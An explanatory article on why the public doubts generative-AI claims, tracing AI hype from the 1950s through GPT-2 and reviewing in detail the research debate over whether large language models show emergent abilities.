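# Public distrust of generative AI claims: hype, emergence and the warnings of former insiders

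## Background: the terms, and AI promises before 2022

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. The companies that build such systems have since made large claims about them, and some former employees have warned of disaster. Many people doubt both the claims and the warnings. AI researchers were already making large promises in the 1950s, and critics of today's claims often cite how those promises turned out.

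The disputed statements are of three kinds, each needing a different check. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain task at a certain level, for example that a chatbot can pass the bar exam. To check it, someone gives the system the task under conditions that rule out copying and counts the correct answers.

An explanation is a statement about why a system behaves as it does. One person might say that the chatbot passes because it reasons about the law, and another that it has memorised similar questions. The score cannot show which is right, because the chatbot would be expected to pass in either case. An experimenter has to change something that would affect the results differently under each explanation, such as the wording or the facts of the questions, and see whether the chatbot still answers correctly.

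A warning concerns harm that has not happened yet, so no test today can confirm it outright. People can still check the present evidence for it, and whether the speaker has named anything that should happen first if the warning is right. Hopeful forecasts cannot be confirmed in advance either. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises of a machine able to do all human intellectual work are nearly impossible to verify, because they set no fixed date for its arrival.

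### Language models, benchmarks and access

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". To write, the program picks one of these according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, attributes both the human sound of the output and its confidently worded errors to this procedure. A sentence is probably true, on this account, if it follows a strong pattern in the training text, but otherwise it may only look true.

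The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, set through training rather than by hand. The training software gives the model a passage, takes the probability p that the model assigned to the word that actually came next, and computes an error, −ln p. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the error is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To turn this text predictor into an assistant, companies add further rounds of training in which people or programs rate its answers. "Scale" usually means the number of parameters and the amount of text and computation used. The question of "emergent abilities" is whether some skills appear only beyond a certain scale.

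Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes the standard safeguard of scoring a system on "held-out" data, which its developers did not use to build it. This is hard to guarantee when the training text includes much of the web, where test questions and answers also circulate.

A high test score can be misleading even when nobody has cheated. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, cites work by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao on BERT, a Google language model that had scored well on a test of understanding arguments. Niven and Kao found that BERT was exploiting accidental cues in the test, such as the presence of the word "not". When they rewrote the questions to make these cues useless, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The original score was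 real, but it was wrong to describe it as evidence that BERT understood arguments. Thais recommends that researchers report such results as high accuracy on a named multiple-choice test rather than as "language understanding".

Outsiders can rarely repeat a company's own tests. Most of the leading companies keep their models' parameters and training text secret, so nobody outside can search that text for the test questions. They also revise the models behind their public services and sometimes announce results from models they have not released. Few universities could afford to build a comparable system. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. Checking exaggerated claims therefore falls to customers, regulators and independent researchers, who, as Thais points out, often lack the means or the access.

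Outsiders can still test some AI systems. Anyone can test a model whose parameters are free to download, and customers can at least put questions to a product on open sale. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through commercial face-analysis programs, which got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. They could do this without seeing the companies' code because they had a set of photographs with known answers.

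### Hype and criti-hype

Hype, in the plainest sense, means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. Thais defines AI hype more strictly, as any claim about performance or capability that lacks support from experiment or rigorous theory. Thais also requires experimental results to hold outside the original experiment.

Under either definition, hype can turn out to be true. Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem in 2015, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in 2017 that it was possible "right now". Neither had the evidence to support his claim. In 2020 Waymo began selling the public rides in driverless cars in part of the Phoenix area. The earlier statements were still misleading, because they implied that the work was nearly over when years of it remained.

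Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads the inflated claims it attacks. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be*, gives the example of US Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried in 2021 that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Sharma thinks software cannot read emotions from faces, so Merkley was accepting the sellers' claims about their product. Banning the software at protests would leave employers free to try it on job applicants and would lend its manufacturers some credibility.

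The term "criti-hype" is easy to misuse, because anyone who applies it to a criticism is asserting that the criticism relies on inflated claims, and that needs evidence too. Haigh applies it to a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction that hundreds of AI experts signed in 2023. This reading is close to the argument that warnings are marketing.

### The Dartmouth proposal and the perceptron

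The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The applicants proposed that ten men work for two months from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves.

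The Dartmouth proposal was more careful than its reputation suggests. It said that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in a summer, and it labelled its central idea a conjecture. Bender regards "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term from the start and the word "conjecture" as a way to avoid defending the idea. One of the proposal's more definite judgments now looks wrong. It said the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of machines, rather than a lack of machine capacity, but the methods behind today's systems needed faster hardware that took decades to arrive.

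The workshop came nowhere near producing a thinking machine, as Judith Hertog recounts in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, but the field kept its name and its prestige. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, another column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh counts four AI researchers among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations, but no such machines existed by 1985.

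In 1958, the press made even stronger claims about the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had designed it with money from the US Navy. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", a line Danielle Williams quotes in The Conversation's *We've been here before*. Another newspaper ran the headline "Shades of Frankenstein!", according to Dartmouth's *A Forgotten Pioneer of AI, Recovered Through Poetry and Biography* (2026).

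Some of these claims came from Rosenblatt himself. Rosenblatt (1958) opened an article in the laboratory's own magazine by announcing a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". His predictions later in the article were more modest. He calculated from theory that a perceptron with two sets of 100 association units (simulated nerve cells), trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, should recognise a figure it had already seen with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. He added that simulations on an IBM computer had confirmed the main predictions. He also admitted that this version could not form categories by itself. When left alone, it drifted towards giving the same answer to every input.

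Rosenblatt did deliver a learning procedure, with a proof that if some setting of the machine's adjustable weights does the task, the procedure will find one. Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal and later the perceptron's best-known critic, at first did not believe the result but came to admire it. For some tasks, however, no such setting exists, so training cannot succeed. One example is XOR, which requires the machine to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, a perceptron with two inputs outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, and otherwise outputs 0. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ cannot be negative. Each input alone must produce a 1, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, which is at least θ, so the machine wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

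Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of such limits in 1969, and neural networks, the family of methods that includes the perceptron, lost much of their standing. Bernard Widrow of Stanford had built a rival device called the adaline, and he changed the meaning of its name from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element". Solving the XOR problem required an extra, hidden layer of units and a way to pass errors back through the network. That solution arrived some fifteen years after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, according to the Indian Institute of Science's *The Perceptron* (2026).

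The perceptron complicates any simple view of AI promises. In Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*, the Cornell computer scientist Kilian Weinberger says that people heard "You can build a brain", when the machine imitated a single neuron. The Navy's forecast was absurd as a statement about 1958. Yet today's language models are neural networks, descended from the idea that the perceptron's critics had dismissed.

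### ELIZA and Dreyfus

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) promised very little for ELIZA, the conversation program he published in 1966. It searched the user's typed sentence for a keyword, applied a template attached to that word, and returned the user's own phrase as a question, as a psychotherapist might. If the user typed "I am unhappy", the reply might be a question about how long the user had been unhappy. The program stored no facts about unhappiness or any other subject.

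Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write ELIZA, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed automated therapy along the same lines. These reactions alarmed Weizenbaum, and in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued against handing human judgment to machines. ELIZA did little for the field's technical reputation, but it has remained useful as evidence that people readily credit understanding to anything that converses in proper sentences. An impressive chat is therefore poor evidence for a capability claim.

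SHRDLU, a much cleverer program that Terry Winograd built at MIT for a 1971 thesis, answered complicated English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Textbooks reprinted its famous dialogue for decades. Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program had never worked reliably, even in its own small world, as Haigh relates in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also in Communications of the ACM.

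The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that such programs would work only in small worlds. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued against the assumption that thinking consists of applying rules to facts. He argued that people rely on know-how they cannot spell out and on a sense of which facts matter in a given situation. If a programmer writes rules for judging what is relevant, the program needs further rules for when to apply those, without end. Dreyfus therefore expected quick success on closed problems followed by a stall, and compared the field's optimists to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

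Most AI researchers scorned Dreyfus, and he became easier to dismiss in 1967, when he lost to a chess program after mocking how weak such programs were. But his criticism had some influence. Haigh notes in a set of lecture slides that during the 1970s researchers turned from general methods of reasoning to the problem of representing background knowledge, partly because of criticism from Weizenbaum and Dreyfus. Dreyfus's case was strongest against programs with hand-written rules, and it has less force against networks that learn from examples, because nobody has to spell out the know-how for them.

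### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

By then, funders were also questioning the research. Funding for machine translation in the United States largely ended after 1966, when a government-sponsored committee called ALPAC reported unfavourably on its progress. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI, and he reported in 1973. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but rejected the ambition to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence, where he found that results had fallen far short of the promises.

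Many histories, including Bender's, call what followed the first "AI winter", a period when disappointed funders withdrew. Haigh disputes this. He says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. American military funding did tighten, but Congress had just barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without direct military relevance, a rule that applied well beyond AI. Meanwhile, membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so a few famous centres may well have suffered while the field as a whole grew. Either way, the familiar story of a public verdict followed by a general collapse is less certain than its frequent retelling suggests.

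Nobody disputes that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as a few hundred or a few thousand rules. The best advertisement for them was XCON, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who founded three companies in the field, warned that without massive public investment the United States would lose its lead in computing to Japan. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began a large AI programme, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

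Some researchers foresaw the trouble. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He described a worst case in which the military programme failed, the start-up companies folded, and everybody hurriedly renamed their projects. Much of what he described came to pass. The agency gave up its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. According to Haigh's tally in Communications of the ACM, no AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. People who worked on what the public would now call AI described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition.

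When someone making a claim today offers only confidence, this record is a good reason for doubt, since Simon and Rosenblatt were confident too. But it is a poor guide to which technologies will fail. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which came to market at about the same time. Both started from bold and disputed ideas, had impressive prototypes, and reached customers through start-ups close to universities. A buyer judging by the sales talk could not have told them apart, yet databases went on to make Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses.

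Doubters have been wrong too. In a leading AI textbook of 1983, Elaine Rich spent two sentences dismissing learning programs that start from a random network, because none had had any success. In the 2010s such networks beat the best players of the board game Go and predicted the shapes of proteins, and the protein work won a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. The failures before 2010 mostly involved hand-written rules, so they are little guide to systems built another way. Past broken promises give people good reason to want present claims tested, but don't show that those claims are false.

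### The staged release of GPT-2

The dispute over GPT-2 was about how dangerous it was. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory little known outside the field, announced the language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from about eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for several mostly coherent paragraphs. The best-known sample was a mock news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

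OpenAI held back the full model and published a paper and a version less than a tenth of its size. Its staff feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent emails. They admitted they were unsure of the decision and called it an experiment, but argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish.

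Headlines turned OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model into a story about an AI "too dangerous to release". Many researchers saw the decision as publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing the results. Another objection was that withholding the model would hinder academics more than well-funded propagandists. Two recent graduates of Brown University gave that objection some support in August 2019, when they released their own copy of the full-sized model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

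OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detection program recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse.

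That outcome supports the critics on this model. It does not prove that nobody misused it, because people who fake text do not disclose it and OpenAI could not monitor copies running on other people's machines. It also does not show whether the fear was sincere. The kind of misuse that OpenAI's staff had described appeared later, with stronger models. In May 2024 the company reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that were using its systems to write comments and articles, and that none of them appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so.

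## Emergent abilities: the claim of 2022 and the tests of it

By 2022 language models had grown far larger than GPT-2, and researchers wanted to know whether they could predict what still larger models would be able to do. They could predict one quantity, a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Loss falls along a regular curve as developers add parameters, text and computation. These curves, known as scaling laws, had held as the computation used for training grew more than ten-million-fold.

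Some skills did not seem to follow any such curve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of cases in which small models failed completely at a task and large ones managed it. Nine of the sixteen authors worked at Google Research, which was building such models. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, scores stay near random guessing up to some critical size and then climb well above it. They compared this to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice.

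Most of their cases came from few-shot prompting, in which a researcher types a few solved examples and a new question, then lets the model continue the text. On three-digit addition, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, but the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) takes these scores from earlier work by Deep Ganguli and colleagues. Another case is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully or repeats common falsehoods. DeepMind's model Gopher did no better than guessing with 7 billion parameters or fewer, but with 280 billion it scored more than 20 per cent above guessing.

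Experts have guessed wrong about what larger models would be able to do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested building one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

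Wei and colleagues did not claim that size alone produced emergent abilities. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training text. They also pointed out that harmful abilities could emerge as unpredictably as useful ones. That possibility attracted readers well beyond specialists in language.

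### The older meaning of emergence

Wei and colleagues traced their use of the word to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of their paper, so theirs is now the meaning many people in AI know. Scientists who study complex systems use the word differently.

Water consists of molecules, each with its own position and momentum, but an engineer can ignore them and predict how water will flow through a pipe from a few bulk quantities such as pressure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a scientific tradition in which such quantities are emergent because they allow a much shorter description that still predicts what happens. Emergence in this sense doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

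The 2022 definition keeps Anderson's idea that more of the same parts can produce something new. But it replaces the shorter description with surprise and abruptness, which can occur without emergence in the older sense. A computer program missing its last few lines may do nothing useful, then start working as soon as a programmer adds them. Krakauer and colleagues use an example like this to argue that a sudden gain in performance is not in itself emergence.

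### The argument from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation of the jumps. They suggested that the models had been improving steadily and that the rule researchers used to mark the answers made the improvement look sudden.

A model's answer consists of tokens, which can be words, word fragments or digits. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so p rises smoothly if the loss falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose the correct answer has L tokens and the model gets credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability pᴸ.

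For an answer of five symbols, this gives:

| Chance that each symbol is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-symbol accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the share of answers that are wholly right, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Each increase lowers the average number of wrong symbols by exactly one. Performance therefore appears to rise increasingly steeply if a researcher plots the middle column, but follows a straight line if they plot the last column.

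The same formula can be run backwards on GPT-3's addition scores. If a three-digit sum needs three correct symbols, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent imply that each symbol was right with a probability of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The first step roughly doubled the size of the model and added 0.21 to that probability. The second made the model thirteen times larger, which is nearly four doublings, and added 0.50. The model's accuracy on single symbols therefore grew more slowly per doubling in the stretch where its score on whole sums rose most. This calculation is rough because symbols in a sum are not independent (a missed carry makes the next digit wrong as well). Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the assumption of independence is false and use it as an approximation.

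Small tests make weak models look worse than they are. A model that gets each symbol right with probability 0.3 gets a whole five-symbol answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 per cent, and the model has a 78 per cent chance of getting every answer wrong. If that happens, the researcher plots a zero, and readers conclude that the model cannot do the task. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same model would get about 24 right.

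Multiple-choice tests distort results in another way, by making gradual improvement look sudden. A model usually gets a mark only if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Suppose the best wrong option has a probability of 0.30 and the right one rises from 0.20 to 0.25 to 0.29 as the models grow. Each model scores zero on that question, but the next small improvement earns full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that if a hidden score rises steadily with scale and the test records only whether it has passed a threshold, the recorded result can jump from 0 to 1 without any jump in the hidden score.

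Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that scoring long answers by exact match could make small, compounding gains look like emergence. They also checked six tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump. On all six, the loss was already improving in models that still scored near chance. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the warning into testable predictions.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, BIG-Bench and the vision models

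The first test used GPT-3 because outsiders could query it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored whole answers as right or wrong, accuracy on the longer problems showed the familiar jump as the model grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with size. When they scored whole answers again but used many more questions, even the smallest model performed above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as pᴸ predicts.

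For other models they had only published results, so they turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Wei and colleagues had drawn many of their examples from it. If the abilities appeared suddenly, the jumps should show up under most reasonable ways of scoring, but at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods showed any. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92 per cent appeared under just two methods, exact matching and the multiple-choice rule.

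The 92 per cent is the share of claimed abilities that appeared under those two methods, not the share that disappeared under another measure. Schaeffer and colleagues could test only a few of the abilities for that. The share would also be high if most of the tasks happened to use those two methods. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their direct check on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. When they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues point out that this check covered three tasks, one of which had shown no jump under the first measure either.

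In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce sudden abilities in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs whose error fell below a cutoff they chose, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild images suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth. Determining whether a scoring rule produced the jumps in a particular language model requires evidence from that model.

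Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed abilities "appear to be mirages induced by researcher analyses", but that nothing in their paper ruled out real ones. The paper won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, made a bolder claim, reporting Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps stop worrying that larger models will be unpredictable. The paper's evidence, from four sizes of GPT-3 and a handful of LaMDA tasks, cannot support that claim.

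### Whole answers, smooth measures and prediction

Partial credit is good for tracking a model's progress but often bad for judging whether anyone can use the model. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. Someone adding up an invoice needs every digit to be right, so a rise from 17 to 59 per cent in fully correct answers matters a great deal to them, however smoothly accuracy on single digits improved. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want from it.

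Berti and colleagues also doubt that the curves were as smooth as the 2023 paper claimed. When Schaeffer and colleagues showed that small models scored above zero, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 100 per cent looks the same as the distance from 1 to 10. On a linear scale, the rise from 10 to 100 per cent still looks like a jump. The objection is fair, but the data cannot settle it, because no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters was publicly available. A steep slope and a sudden step would look the same across a gap that wide. The gap in the Gopher results, between 7 and 280 billion, is even wider.

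The BIG-Bench count depended on a cutoff too. Schaeffer and colleagues used an "emergence score", the range of a model family's results divided by the typical step from one size to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, a case had to score above 100 to count. They would consider anything above 20. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The range is 85 and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below even the looser cutoff, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump.

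The early evidence on whether jumps survive a smooth measure was weak. Wei and colleagues still found jumps when they rescored three writing tasks with measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. But simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a slight change in the error rate per token can greatly change BLEU and a similar measure called ROUGE-L-Sum, so partial credit does not guarantee a smooth measure. Better evidence came later, from researchers who trained their own models.

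A curve that looks smooth in hindsight may still have been hard to predict. Wei and colleagues found that the loss was improving below the jump, but added that they could not predict from this the scale at which the score would start to rise. In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues studied the same problem with five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice score depends on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong options as well as to the right one, and they found that each step in converting the model's probabilities into a score weakened the link with scale. This is a substantial concession to the other side, because it means that changing the measure can remove the jump from a graph of existing models and still leave a developer unable to predict the next model's score.

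Researchers have since had some success at forecasting emergent abilities. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in several tests by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions worsened and then improved, while performance on easy questions improved, worsened and then improved again. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat before rising sharply. Wu and Lo forecast this rise better than the standard method did by fitting the easy and hard questions separately, though they needed results from existing models to sort the questions.

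Another method, which Berti and colleagues describe, is to train small models further on a task and observe how far this lowers the size at which the skill appears. Charlie Snell and colleagues used it to anticipate jumps in models up to four times larger, whereas the step in the GPT-3 example, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, was more than thirteenfold. OpenAI reported predicting aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, but it did not disclose the method and acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

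### Loss thresholds

Size is a crude measure of how much a model has learned. LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, because Meta had trained it on more and cleaner text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced size with loss, which reflects how much a model has learned, whatever its size or training data. The team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve sets of tasks.

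On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. At the same loss, model size made no visible difference to the scores. Another 28 small models, trained from scratch on different amounts of text, followed the same pattern.

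Du and colleagues then repeated the multiple-choice tests with smooth measures, as Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended, and found the turning point in the same place. Part of the disagreement comes from how they interpreted the Brier score, on which lower is better. The score did fall before the loss reached 2.2, but a model that knows nothing can lower its score just by becoming less confident. If it gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, its score is (1 − 0.25)² for the right answer plus 3 × 0.25² for the wrong ones, or 0.75. No model did better than that before the threshold, and the early improvement came partly from models spreading probability more evenly across the options.

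On this basis, Du and colleagues proposed defining an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Under the scaling law, a model with N parameters trained on a fixed amount of text has a loss of about L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the part that no increase in size can remove and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. Setting this equal to the threshold loss η and solving for N gives a critical size of N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). Models score at chance until they exceed this size, which is the pattern Wei and colleagues had described.

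This is good evidence that some skills appear only past a threshold, whichever measure is used. It is weaker evidence for sudden leaps, because scores climbed gradually beyond the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, since loss depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens. Loss is also not always a reliable guide to ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who trained two copies of Meta's Llama 2 further in Basque, one on Basque alone and one with 20 per cent English mixed in. The two copies became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the one trained with some English showed a sudden gain on the test questions, of eight points within 2,000 training steps. The other had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

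The clearest jump under a smooth measure comes from memorising facts. Gu and colleagues (2025), also in the survey, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model retained almost none of their facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Above that share, it learned them. The change appeared in the loss, so a scoring threshold could not have caused it. Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to limited capacity: training uses a model's parameters where they reduce total error most, which excludes rare facts until they become common enough or the model large enough.

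### Luck in training

In nearly all of these graphs, each point represents a single training run, a weakness that neither side had examined closely. Training a large model is so expensive that developers seldom do it twice. But training starts from random parameter values and usually goes through the text in random order, so two models of the same size can turn out differently.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. As network size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

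Suppose that models of five increasing sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of success. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might see the first three fail and the last two succeed, and report that the ability emerges at the fourth size. Another laboratory, with different luck, could place it at the second. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of variation in series of runs that used the same data and settings, some of which gave smooth curves and others sudden ones.

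They also checked whether the scoring method had produced the two groups. The groups remained when they replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token in each answer. One change was abrupt on any measure, because networks with fewer than three layers never succeeded and some runs succeeded as soon as the depth reached three. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so a researcher who did one run per size would have put the threshold too high.

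To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, scrambled the final layers and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the retrained versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups by MMLU score, while those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not. But the lower group scored near zero because it had not learned to reply in the required form, and many in the upper group scored about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Much of the split therefore reflected whether a model had learned the answer format. No one has published hundreds of full training runs for a model of GPT-3's size, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will soon.

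The finding also helps explain a result that seems to contradict the others. Sun and Wang (2025), whom Berti and colleagues discuss at length, analysed public test results for two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Those models came from many developers with different methods, so averaging over them would be expected to smooth out jumps in individual families, just as the share of successful runs rises smoothly even though each run either succeeds or fails.

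### Evidence from inside the networks

Krakauer and colleagues think the argument about curves cannot settle whether anything has emerged. In a crystal, complex properties arise from many simple, similar atoms. A language model, by contrast, takes in an enormous amount of human writing, and training adjusts each of its parameters individually, so a new skill may simply reflect what the text contained. In their view, researchers who call a skill emergent must look inside the network and find a simpler structure that explains it. They list five signs, at least some of which should be present: a new internal organisation that comes with scale, a phase change, compressed representations, new basic building blocks, and skills that carry over to different tasks.

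The best-known candidate Krakauer and colleagues consider is a network that other researchers had trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never been shown. The 2022 definition would not cover this, because no increase in size was involved. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call it emergence, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics". They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is suggestive and incomplete. They are firmer that a collection of impressive skills, such as a pocket calculator has, does not amount to intelligence, which they take to mean solving many problems with few ideas.

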